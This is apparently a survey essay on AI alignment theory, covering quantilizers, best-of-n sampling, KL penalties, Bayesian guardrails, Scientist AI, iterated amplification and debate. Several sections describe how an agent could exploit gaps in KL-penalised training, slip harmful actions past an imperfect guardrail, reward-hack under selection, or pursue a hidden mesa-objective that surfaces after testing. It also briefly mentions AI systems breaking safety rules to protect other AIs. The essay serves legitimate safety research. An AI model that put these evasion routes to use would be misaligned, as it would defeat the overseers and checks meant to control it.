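*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) reported that nobody had yet applied assistance games to modern language-model agents and extended their definition to goals that are open-ended and change during a conversation. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, then ran an experiment that included most parts of the proposal. They trained small language models in conversations of up to five exchanges. The simulated user and the judges knew what the user wanted, but the assistant didn't.

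Suh and colleagues trained assistants with different simulated users, keeping everything else the same, then tested the assistants with 283 people. When the simulated user was a language model instructed to act like a person, people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. This rose to 58% when the researchers first trained the simulated user on real people's messages.

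A larger simulated user helped only if it had learned from real people. On a benchmark based on real conversations, increasing the size of such a simulated user from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate over the original assistant from 68% to 75%. Making simulated users larger brought no clear gain when they only played a role. In this experiment, more computing power did not make up for a lack of data about people. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also trains assistants with simulated users, and compares rewards from the simulated user with rewards from a separate judge.

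*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies an assistance game without any training. Existing planners can't handle goals written in ordinary language, so the paper's system, REVOIR, uses a language model to list a few things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks one only if the expected improvement outweighs the inconvenience of asking.

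Suppose a request has a 70% chance of meaning one thing and a 30% chance of meaning another, and a correct response is worth 1. Acting immediately on the likelier meaning is worth 0.7 on average. If asking a question would settle the meaning but reduce the value by 0.1, asking is worth 0.9, so the assistant should ask. But if the user can correct a mistake afterwards with the same 0.1 reduction, acting immediately is worth 0.97 on average, so the assistant should act without asking.

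In a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of simulated users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions. REVOIR asked roughly a fifth as many questions as that model. General-purpose reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions when they reasoned more, so extra computation alone didn't make them better at checking what people meant.

However, REVOIR's short list may leave out what the user wants. It also looks only one step ahead, valuing each question as if the assistant had to act straight after the answer. For example, an assistant may have to book a flight when there are ten possible cities and ten possible dates. A random booking has a 1% chance of being right, which rises to 10% after one answer and 100% after two. If a correct booking is worth 1 and each question lowers the reward by 0.15, neither question looks worthwhile alone,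 although asking both would be worth 0.7. The assistant will therefore book a flight at random unless it considers asking for the city and date together.

Other researchers have tried to help people without working out their goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains an assistant to write only the text that a language model can easily predict, such as routine computer code, and leave the important decisions to the human. This avoids the computation needed to track possible goals, but the assistant can't notice when a user wants something unusual that looks routine.

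## Do safety guarantees survive when the ideal calculation is approximated?

A safety proof often assumes that an agent calculates the exact value of some quantity, such as the probability that an action will cause harm. In practice, a neural network has to estimate it. If the proof only needs the estimate to be roughly right on average, it may still hold with a slightly weaker conclusion. If it needs the estimate never to be too low, a single underestimate can invalidate it, especially when the agent is searching for actions that look safe.

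### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced the quantilizer, an agent designed by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. It starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It then ranks the actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the best one it can find. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10%.

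Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards the lower-ranked actions and scales up the rest until their probabilities add up to one. The rest had a total probability of q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a would do, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

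Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a)

A q-quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the distribution it samples from. If an employee's unnoticed mistakes cost $5 a day on average, a 0.1-quantilizer based on that employee would cost at most $50 a day on average. This bound holds even if nobody knows what c is and the agent's value estimates ignore it completely.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy has a better guarantee of this kind. An adversary hiding the harm would put it all on the action whose probability the agent had increased the most. An agent that always takes the best-looking action may have increased that action's probability from one in a billion to certainty.

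The proof fails if hidden effects can be good as well as bad. Suppose a person takes two actions equally often, one with a hidden benefit of 100 and the other with a hidden harm of 100, so the hidden effects average zero. If the harmful action looks slightly better, a 0.5-quantilizer will always choose it. Carey shows that pure imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee when hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited. The forum post *when to use quantilization* argues that unlimited effects in both directions are the realistic assumption for a fully general autonomous agent, because its actions can have complicated effects far into the future.

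Carey also trained networks to act as quantilizers in three simple games with misleading scores. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned. A reinforcement learner leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than the reinforcement learners on the real goal in all three games, but clearly beat pure imitation only in the hopping game. They did somewhat worse than imitation in video pinball, the only game that met the conditions of Taylor's theorem.

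A network can only approximate the trusted distribution. If it never gives an action more than twice its true probability, the limit on expected harm doubles, to 2/q times the person's own expected harm. But if the network gives a probability of one in a thousand to an action the person would never take, a 0.1-quantilizer may take that action 1% of the time. The person's own expected harm doesn't include harm from that action, so no multiple of it is guaranteed to limit the quantilizer's expected harm.

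### Picking the best of n samples

A language model can produce far too many answers for anyone to rank. Developers can instead draw n answers, score each one, and use the highest-scoring one. This method, called best-of-n sampling, takes about n times as much compute to run as generating a single answer.

Suppose each sample has a probability p of being bad in some way. The chosen answer can be bad only if at least one of the n samples is bad. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np. If p is one in a million and n is 100, the probability that the chosen answer is bad is at most one in ten thousand.

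This guarantee survives approximation unusually well because it holds for any method of scoring. The scoring network can be inaccurate, or even prefer bad answers, without breaking the limit. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a more exact formula for scores rescaled to spread evenly from 0 to 1. An answer with a score of u becomes n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. When n is 100, an answer that scores higher than 90% of the others becomes more than 300 times less likely, because a higher-scoring answer nearly always turns up. A bad answer becomes close to 100 times as likely only if it scores near the top.

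The limit gives little protection if bad answers are fairly common or n is large:

| Chance that one sample is bad | Highest possible chance, best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | Nearly 100% |

The guarantee is also weak for agents that make many choices. If an agent makes a million choices a day, taking the best of 100 samples each time might raise the number of bad choices from one a day to 100. If a disaster takes three steps in a row, each with a probability of one in a thousand, the original model causes it one time in a billion. Taking the best of 100 at every step can raise this to almost one in a thousand. Taylor found the same kind of weakness in ordinary quantilizers, which behave poorly in repeated games.

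Developers could restore the hundredfold limit by sampling 100 complete plans and choosing among those. This method is safer, but it would almost never find a long plan that is good throughout. If one step in ten is good, only one in 10²⁰ plans consists of 20 good steps, so finding one would take an infeasible number of samples.

A limit on rare disasters doesn't ensure that the chosen answers are good. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the exact effect of selecting by score for a model with only five possible outputs. Under one misleading score, the true reward fell below the original model's average of 0.3085 as selection became stronger. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a similar problem in systems that control robots, where selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores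 were too high as the number of samples grew. One remedy is to choose at random among several high-scoring candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead proposes being pessimistic about the scores.

### Penalties for straying from a model of a person

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they usually penalise it for straying too far from a base model that has learned to predict human text. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

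KL(π ‖ β) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / β(a) )

Here π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, and β(a) is the probability under the base model. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. An agent that always takes an action with a base probability of one in a thousand has a divergence of 6.9 nats. If that base probability were zero, the divergence would be infinite.

This would be a strong safeguard if β were a trusted person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that it becomes unreliable when β is a Bayesian model of that person, even if the Bayesian calculation is exact. Suppose the person would never delete their company's backups. The model has seen only some of the person's behaviour, so it can't rule out deletion and gives it a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that deletes the backups then has a divergence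 of only 6.9 nats from the model, although its divergence from the person is infinite. Training doesn't fix this, because it mainly penalises the model for giving low probability to things the person does.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows how an agent could exploit the gap. Their ideal imitator considers every computable rule that might describe the person and gives more weight to shorter programs, as AIXI does with possible worlds. For any rule that fits the person's behaviour so far, there is another program that follows the same rule until an event that has never happened before, such as the first email of 2040, then does whatever maximises the agent's reward. Both programs make the same predictions about the past, so past data can't favour either.

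The altered program needs only enough extra code to describe the event, the reward and a search for good plans, along with one technical quantity. If this takes Δ extra bits, the altered program has at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight. If Δ is 20, the imitator must give a probability of about one in a million to the person suddenly becoming a reward maximiser in 2040. An agent that waits until then to start maximising reward incurs a divergence of at most about 14 nats in total, however long it continues.

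More training data helps very little. It leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A quantilizer based on the same imitator would be better protected. With q = 0.1, it could raise the probability of this behaviour from one in a million to at most one in 100,000, while a limit of 14 nats allows the agent to make the behaviour certain.

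The problem isn't specific to KL divergence, and it is worse with total variation distance, another common measure. If that distance is limited to 1%, an agent could take the reward-maximising action 1% of the time even if the base were a perfect copy of a person who would never take it.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument with Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent earned more reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as more positive. The agent's behaviour could diverge from Mixtral's by at most 10 or 20 nats over the whole 256-token conversation.

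With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program scored the empty reply as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. The first few silences used up much of the allowance. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing used up very little more of it. With 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts, it rated the original Mixtral teacher better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

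With a total divergence allowance of ten nats, an agent can make certain an event that has a probability of one in 22,000 under the model of people. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent strayed further from real people than from the model of them. When conversations were longer but the total allowance was the same, empty replies became more frequent with 20 nats and stayed about as frequent with 10, so a low average divergence per token can be misleading.

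The experiment is decent evidence that simple, unhuman behaviour incurs little penalty under a predictive model, but weaker evidence for the whole theorem. Mixtral isn't an exact Bayesian imitator, and the experiment doesn't show that behaviour with very high reward is usually simple. The behaviour it produced was also rude rather than dangerous.

### Trusting the most worrying plausible hypothesis

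Cohen and Hutter had already studied a more cautious agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Like an infra-Bayesian agent, it judges each action by the worst case over a set of possibilities, here plausible models of the world. It can also hand control to a human mentor. If the set of models is large enough, the agent has a high probability of never causing an event of a kind that has never happened before.

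Cohen and colleagues use a similar set to address the problem with imitators. They rank hypotheses from most to least probable and keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. For example, if three hypotheses have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2, the second hypothesis stays because 0.3 is more than 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, but the third is dropped because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

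The pessimistic imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives it. Suppose one hypothesis gives the person a 90% chance of sending an email and a 10% chance of waiting, while the other gives 70% and 30%. The imitator sends the email with probability 70%, waits with probability 10%, and asks for help the other 20% of the time. If the set of hypotheses contains the true description of the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. An agent's divergence from the person is again infinite if it might delete backups that the person would never delete. Requests for help also become rare over time, because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum.

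Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the same set to decide whether an action is safe. They compare it to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. The average opinion may be wrong, but the true probability of harm can't be higher than the highest estimate on the committee. A guardrail, meaning a check that can block an agent's actions, therefore rejects any action that a sufficiently plausible hypothesis considers too dangerous. This limit holds at all times with probability 1 − δ if

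α < δ × (prior probability of the true hypothesis)

This condition makes the calculation enormous. If the shortest program for the true hypothesis has 100 bits, its prior probability is about 10⁻³⁰. A guarantee with 99% confidence then requires α below about 10⁻³², so the set could contain nearly 10³² hypotheses.

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a game small enough for exact calculation. An agent chose among ten slot machines for up to 25 rounds. Each machine's average payout depended on ten yes-or-no features, and the agent had to learn which features mattered, so there were 1,024 hypotheses. Any payout above a threshold made the machine explode and ended the game. When α was small, the guardrail rejected nearly every action, so there were few explosions but very little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected almost nothing and explosions were frequent. For values in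 between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the hypotheses, and sometimes worse.

Even a guardrail that used the true hypothesis led to many explosions if it allowed a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that risk give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. As with best-of-n sampling, a limit on each choice can be far too weak over a long sequence.

### What a network would have to get right

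Developers usually plan to replace these calculations with amortised inference, which means training a network in advance to estimate the posterior quickly. But Bengio and colleagues warn that the cautious set is much harder to approximate than the posterior. Sampling can easily miss a very unlikely hypothesis. This usually has little effect on an average, but the missed hypothesis may be the one that gives the highest estimate of harm.

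Developers could train several networks and use the most cautious answer. Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Five networks trained on the same data might all miss the same danger, and then even the most cautious answer would not account for it.

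An agent can't learn about some dangers from data until it is too late. Suppose an agent could tamper with the system that records harm. While the records are accurate, the data can't distinguish "harm happened" from "the system recorded harm", just as with the wire that carries AIXI's reward. The exact cautious set keeps both hypotheses, so the agent can avoid tampering even the first time. A network that has learned only one of them may have learned the wrong one.

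An agent that searches through many actions can find harmful ones that the guardrail wrongly approves. Suppose the guardrail is a network that wrongly approves one in 10,000 harmful actions. If an agent tries 10,000 harmful variations of a plan and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### Scientist AI and the learned posterior

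Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has since tried to make the network itself less dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. People could use it for research, including on how to build more capable AI safely. It could also supervise agents. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes deploying a software patch and Scientist AI forecasts the likely consequences.

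*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for learning the posterior. A network called the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given other statements. For harder questions, another network, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, and the Predictor averages over them. If the question is whether a mathematical conjecture is true, an intermediate statement might be a sketch of a proof.

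The training data separate facts from claims. If an author wrote that a drug is safe, the only fact recorded is that the author wrote it, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the drug is safe. This should stop it from just imitating what people say. "AI Safety" suggests that imitating human drives may explain some misbehaviour in current systems, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AIs. Developers must also never reward the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions, since that could teach it to influence the world.

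The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause a specified harm too often even behind a guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised networks by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

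This bound has the same form as the quantilizer bound, with random networks as the trusted distribution and C in place of 1/q. But a quantilizer's sampling procedure enforces its limit, while C depends on how gradient descent moves through the space of networks. Bengio and colleagues argue that C and R are both small, but the theorem has to assume this.

The new theorem also covers less than the harm bound of 2024. It concerns errors that combine to produce harm, and approximation alone does not lead training to favour such errors. It doesn't cover ordinary errors caused by too little data or computation, and the Predictor's estimates approach the exact posterior only as computation grows without limit. To allow for errors in the meantime, Bengio and colleagues rely on wide safety margins and on refusing to answer when uncertainty is high.

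As of July 2026, the part of the plan that separates facts from claims still had a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. Bengio and colleagues have made progress on the theory but have not yet made the 2024 guarantee tractable.

### Could the approximation have an aim of its own?

The data and the prior determine every probability in an exact posterior, so a hidden goal cannot change the answers. But a hidden goal could change the answers of a network that approximates the posterior with a small error. Suppose that on one question in a million, the network puts the probability of some harm at 1% when the exact answer is 50%. This adds less than two millionths of a nat to its average error, an increase that developers would almost certainly not notice.

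*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, describes one way such errors might come to serve a goal. Training is an optimiser because it searches for weights that perform well. The network it finds may also be an optimiser, searching for actions or answers that score well by some standard of its own. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser. Inner alignment is the problem of making a mesa-optimiser's goal match the goal of training.

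Limited memory may favour networks that search for good actions. No network could store the best move for every chess position, but a short search program can work out good moves in new positions. Training on a wide range of tasks might likewise favour a compact, general search method over millions of separate rules. The search needs a goal, and many goals would produce equally good behaviour during training. A network whose goal is to predict accurately and one whose goal is to pass its tests might give the same answers during testing but different answers afterwards.

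Limited running time, by contrast, makes search less likely, because searching takes many steps and a single forward pass allows only a fixed number. This objection is reasonable for small predictors but weaker for systems that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In Scientist AI, the Explainer gives the Predictor this extra time. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer's reasoning consists of readable statements, so people could notice one that described a hidden plan, and that training penalises explanations that don't support their conclusions. They concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words.

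They reply more broadly that a harmful goal would require many coordinated errors, and that such patterns are very rare among networks with the same training error. If a plan depended on 40 independent mistakes, each with a probability of 1%, the chance of all 40 occurring together would be 1 in 10⁸⁰. But a single goal could cause all 40, so the mistakes need not be independent. Such a goal can add little to a program's length. Cohen and colleagues' altered program behaves perfectly until a chosen event and then consistently pursues reward, and it needs only the extra bits that describe the change.

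If that change took 100 bits, and random networks resembled random programs, about one network in 10³⁰ would have it. That fraction would still be negligible if training picked at random among networks with the same error. But if limited memory leads gradient descent to favour networks that search, and some of those search for the wrong thing, C could be very large.

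## Can a trained network stand in for a huge tree of human judgments?

Most of the ideal calculations so far have been sums over hypotheses or searches over plans, but Christiano proposed one made entirely of a person answering questions. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018; first posted in 2016), a man called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as he would if he could use it. In effect, Hugh can consult copies of himself, who can consult further copies. Christiano called this process HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", and thought it was the best precise definition available of a person's enlightened judgment.

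Suppose a city asks Hugh which of two transit systems to build. He asks one copy of himself to compare the costs and another to compare the benefits. The copy working on costs asks other copies about construction, maintenance and disruption. The answers come back up the tree, and Hugh weighs them. Like indirect normativity, this scheme defines a good answer as the one a person would reach after far more thought than anyone has time for, but no single copy has to think for long.

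The problem is the number of copies. If everyone asks ten sub-questions and there are ten levels below Hugh, the tree contains 11,111,111,111 people. At an hour each, they would do about 1.3 million years of continuous work. Christiano guessed that a tree of roughly this size, with a day for each person, could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, though he admitted that most people were less optimistic. The reader who had asked him replied that a day isn't long enough to become fluent in calculus.

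### What the tree could decide

Hugh and his copies could carry out the exhaustive search that Shannon described for chess. Hugh lists the legal moves and asks a copy about each resulting position, and the copies do the same until the game ends.

A tree like this can solve any problem in PSPACE if its depth and the work each person does grow polynomially with the size of the problem. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as recursion of polynomial depth. The tree can't solve anything harder, because one person with enough time could work through it a branch at a time, using only enough paper for notes on the current branch. Such a tree can still be too large to build. By Shannon's count, the tree for chess would need about 10¹²⁰ people.

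In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* and its follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Evan Hubinger removed the limit on the tree's depth. Hugh can then run a program by carrying out one step and asking a copy of himself to continue. Even if he and his copies pass on only messages short enough to read, the tree can solve every problem solvable in exponential time. If they can also use pointers, which are labels for texts of any length, it can solve every problem a computer can solve at all.

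Hubinger's proofs assume a perfectly trained model. A comment on his post argues that if no physical machine can solve PSPACE problems efficiently, none can reach the optimum that the proofs describe, so showing that the optimum is safe doesn't show that a real system is safe. A reply argues that the optimum is still worth knowing about, just as a learning algorithm deserves more trust if someone has proved that it would succeed with unlimited data and computation. This is fair, but it doesn't show how close a real system comes to the optimum. Polynomial time is also a poor model of what a person can do, since a person can solve a tiny NP-complete puzzle but can't multiply a trillion numbers.

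HCH may also have more than one solution. If everyone passes the question on unchanged, any answer is consistent with the definition. One reader imagined an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that bad solutions might exist when questions don't get simpler as they are passed down, and that designers would have to rule them out instead of relying on the method to find a good one.

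### How iterated amplification avoids building the tree

Iterated amplification trains a network to give the answers that such a tree would give. A person with access to the current network can answer harder questions than the network can alone. Developers train the network to give those answers unaided, which makes it a better helper for the next round. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a cycle with four parts:

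1. A person receives a question, puts a few sub-questions to the network, and uses the replies to write an answer. The developers record each decision.
2. Another network learns from these records to imitate the person.
3. The imitator takes the person's place, and with the main network's help it answers a much larger set of questions.
4. The main network learns to give those answers directly, without sub-questions.

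For example, suppose a machine shuffles 64 cards the same way each time, and the question is where a card will be after 32 shuffles. A person can ask where it will be after 16 shuffles, then where a card in that position will be after 16 more. If the network can already answer questions about 16 shuffles, the person needs only two calls to it. Without training, each of those questions would have to be split into two about eight shuffles, and so on down to 32 questions about single shuffles. After training, the network answers questions about 32 shuffles in one pass, and the next cycle can start on 64 shuffles.

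The same saving applies to Hugh's tree. If each of the ten levels takes one cycle of 100,000 training questions, the imitator asks a million sub-questions per cycle, or ten million in total. The finished network then answers questions on its own. Going from ten levels to twenty would double this work but make the full tree ten billion times larger.

The developers avoid an exponential amount of work because they only ever build one level of the tree and rely on the network for everything below it. The network therefore has to generalise correctly from its training questions to others that nobody has worked through. Christiano and colleagues warn that the training questions must cover the sub-questions that will come up, as well as the questions people care about. For realistic tasks, the developers would have to work out what those sub-questions are.

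### Do the errors build up?

Suppose each answer at the bottom of the tree is right 99% of the time, and every other answer is right only if all ten of its sub-answers are. Accuracy falls to 90% one level up, 37% two levels up, and 0.004% three levels up. With ten levels, the answers at the bottom would need an error rate of about one in 100 billion to give Hugh a 90% chance of being right.

Checking can stop errors from building up. If Hugh asks each question three times and takes the majority answer, and the errors are independent, a 1% error rate falls to 0.03%. An answer that relies on ten such sub-answers then has an error rate of about 0.3%, so the error rate falls from one level to the next. But three copies of one network are likely to make the same mistake, in which case voting doesn't help.

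Distillation adds mistakes of its own, since the network imitates its training answers imperfectly. The network might also acquire a goal that those answers don't reveal, as a learned optimiser could. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), also by Hubinger, therefore adds a check to the cycle. A person aided by the model inspects it each time the developers update the version that it learns to imitate. This works only if the aided person can recognise a flaw in the model that is helping them.

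Even if training goes well, the result is a network's prediction of what a person would say after consulting that same network, rather than a prediction of what the full tree would say. Christiano expected this to be easier to build but generally less accurate, and his intuition was that it would probably be less capable than the underlying predictor could be. He thought a version that uses reinforcement learning to maximise a person's evaluation was more likely to match the predictor's capability.

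### Training the evaluators

Recursive reward modelling is a version of amplification in which people judge results instead of writing answers. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues propose first training an agent on a user's feedback. That agent helps the user evaluate the work of a second, more capable agent, which then helps evaluate a third. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that developers could train each helper with RLHF.

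Leike and colleagues use the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, which are all easier than writing a novel.

The scheme depends on work being easier to evaluate than to produce. This is often true in mathematics, as with NP problems whose answers are hard to find but quick to check. It is less clear for a novel, where the summary may leave out whatever makes the book good or bad. Leike and colleagues warn that if the helpers neglect some aspect of the work, the new agent may change that aspect in any direction that raises its score. They suggest having one agent list what to check and another look for omissions.

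They also leave open whether one agent's mistakes cause larger mistakes in the next. If someone showed that the errors stay within a limit, the safety of the whole series would follow by induction, but nobody has shown this for a realistic task.

### Early experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five small computing problems, including an abstract form of the card-shuffling problem and finding the shortest path between two of 64 points. A short program split the questions in place of a person. The network never saw correct answers to the hard questions, but it learned almost as quickly as one trained directly on those answers.

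The direct method needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that split the questions. A person could handle 24,000 such calls in ten 40-hour weeks, at one a minute. But amplification used about twice as much computation per question, because the network had to generate its own training answers.

The aided network's accuracy at each depth was slightly lower than the unaided network's accuracy one level down, so errors built up slowly. This is encouraging, though the shuffling questions went only about six levels deep and the splitting program never chose a bad sub-question. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split real problems.

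The research organisation Ought studied whether people can solve a hard problem by working separately on small pieces of it, a question it called factored cognition. The experiments used no machine learning, as Owain Evans noted when he announced the results.

Ought (2020) asked people to judge claims about film reviews they hadn't read. An expert read a review, made a claim about it, and supported it with smaller claims and short quotations. Another expert added opposing quotations. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, and a claim passed only if the judges accepted every step. Without evidence, judges did no better than chance. With two layers of evidence, the method rejected 24 of 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of 24 true ones, for an overall accuracy of 69%.

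Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the data, and accuracy fell to 59% and 55% under two other rules. The method also took a lot of human time, using an average of 32 judgments to assess one claim about a roughly one-page review.

Some mistakes happened because a step left out context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations included the words "kids" and "brats" for them. The rest of the review showed that they were older, but this evidence was too scattered to fit in a short quotation. Ought thought larger trees and better rebuttals would help, but had not yet tested this.

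### Tests with language models

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to split 191 questions that were difficult for the model into parts. The model answered the parts, had people answer any part where its confidence was below 80%, and combined the results into a final answer for each question.

Splitting questions into sub-questions raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 on very hard exam questions and 10 on factual questions that required a search. Each figure comes from at most 30 questions, so all three are imprecise. Splitting did not improve accuracy on any of three tests of detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the sub-questions covered the topic of the conversation and left out the original question of whether the speaker was deceiving anyone.

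*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method in a larger study, with Google's Gemini as the assistant and 3,957 safety-related questions. Committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with it. More worryingly, on the questions that Gemini got wrong when it worked alone, its help lowered the committees' accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one dataset, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the sub-answers, so people were mostly reviewing its work.

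Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't prove the assistance caused the change. If it did, the result is a problem for amplification, which needs people to correct the model. Any mistakes a person accepts from the model go into the next round of training data, and this can happen even while average accuracy rises. Neither study trained a new model on the answers, so neither tested the full cycle.

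Language models can also fill every position in the tree. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested four models released in 2025, comparing accuracy when models looked up several facts themselves and when they had to pass the questions to fresh copies of themselves. For facts from before the models' training cutoffs, both methods were right 77% of the time. For newer facts, accuracy was 75% without delegation and 66% with it.

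These questions were ideal for splitting, because the release year of one book doesn't depend on that of another. The models still lost information between copies. One model needed the release year of the book *The Calamity Club* but asked its copy about a film. Another copy failed to open a web page and didn't report this, so it kept receiving requests that failed for the same reason. Telling the copies to report such failures helped only a little.

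However, a single model could already answer most of these questions, so splitting them up could not help much. Amplification should help most with questions that are too hard for one copy of the model, and Stojanovska and colleagues think training might fix some of the mistakes.

### What if a task does not split?

Critics of factored cognition doubt that small, separate pieces of work can add up to understanding. A mathematician may need months with a subject before seeing which question to ask, but each of Hugh's copies starts afresh. Each remark in a deceptive conversation may look innocent until someone reads them all together.

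Christiano and colleagues reply that the splitting doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do just 10% better than one, the network can learn from their answers, and the next cycle starts with a better network. The copies can also work one after another, so a task that is hard to divide among people working simultaneously may still be suitable. And the finished network may learn to handle the problem as a whole, with the splitting used only to generate its training data.

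These replies are strong when splitting helps a little, but they don't cover cases where it makes answers worse. Gains of 10% per cycle would double performance in about eight cycles if they compounded. But if the copies lose more information than they add, as they did when searching for recent facts, each cycle could train the network on worse answers. Results so far suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the task, so developers would need to know which tasks are suitable before relying on the method. This would be hardest to establish for questions whose answers nobody can check.

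*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) leaves the task whole but divides the supervision by expertise, using labels that rule out an answer. For example, a heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to say that the problem isn't the heart.

A tree also becomes unwieldy when there are too many sub-questions to choose from. Irving and colleagues give the example of finding the best holiday destination. If a person can compare only two places at a time, choosing among a million takes a tree about 20 levels deep. In a debate, one system names a destination and its opponent only has to name a better one.

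## Can an honest debater win without unlimited computing power?

In the debate game from *AI safety via debate*, two AI systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Developers train the systems on these wins and losses, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. Another network can learn to predict the judge's decisions, so people need to judge only some of the debates. After training, a user can take the first answer and skip the debate.

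Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, and the 2018 paper leaves that question to experiments. A debater that knows its opponent's answer is wrong still has to find the flaw in the opponent's argument. Later theoretical work has mostly studied how much computation that takes.

### Debaters that can compute anything

The original theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power and the judge only polynomial time. If both sides play perfectly and the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the same class that Hugh's tree of copies could solve. The tree needs a person at every branching point, while a debate follows a single path down to one small claim that the judge can check.

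Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2²⁰⁰. Alice, one of the debaters, states the total and the number below 2¹⁹⁹, and the difference is her count for the upper half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After 200 rounds only one number is left, and the judge only needs to do some simple arithmetic and check whether that number is prime. If Alice has told the truth throughout, Bob has no false count to point to.

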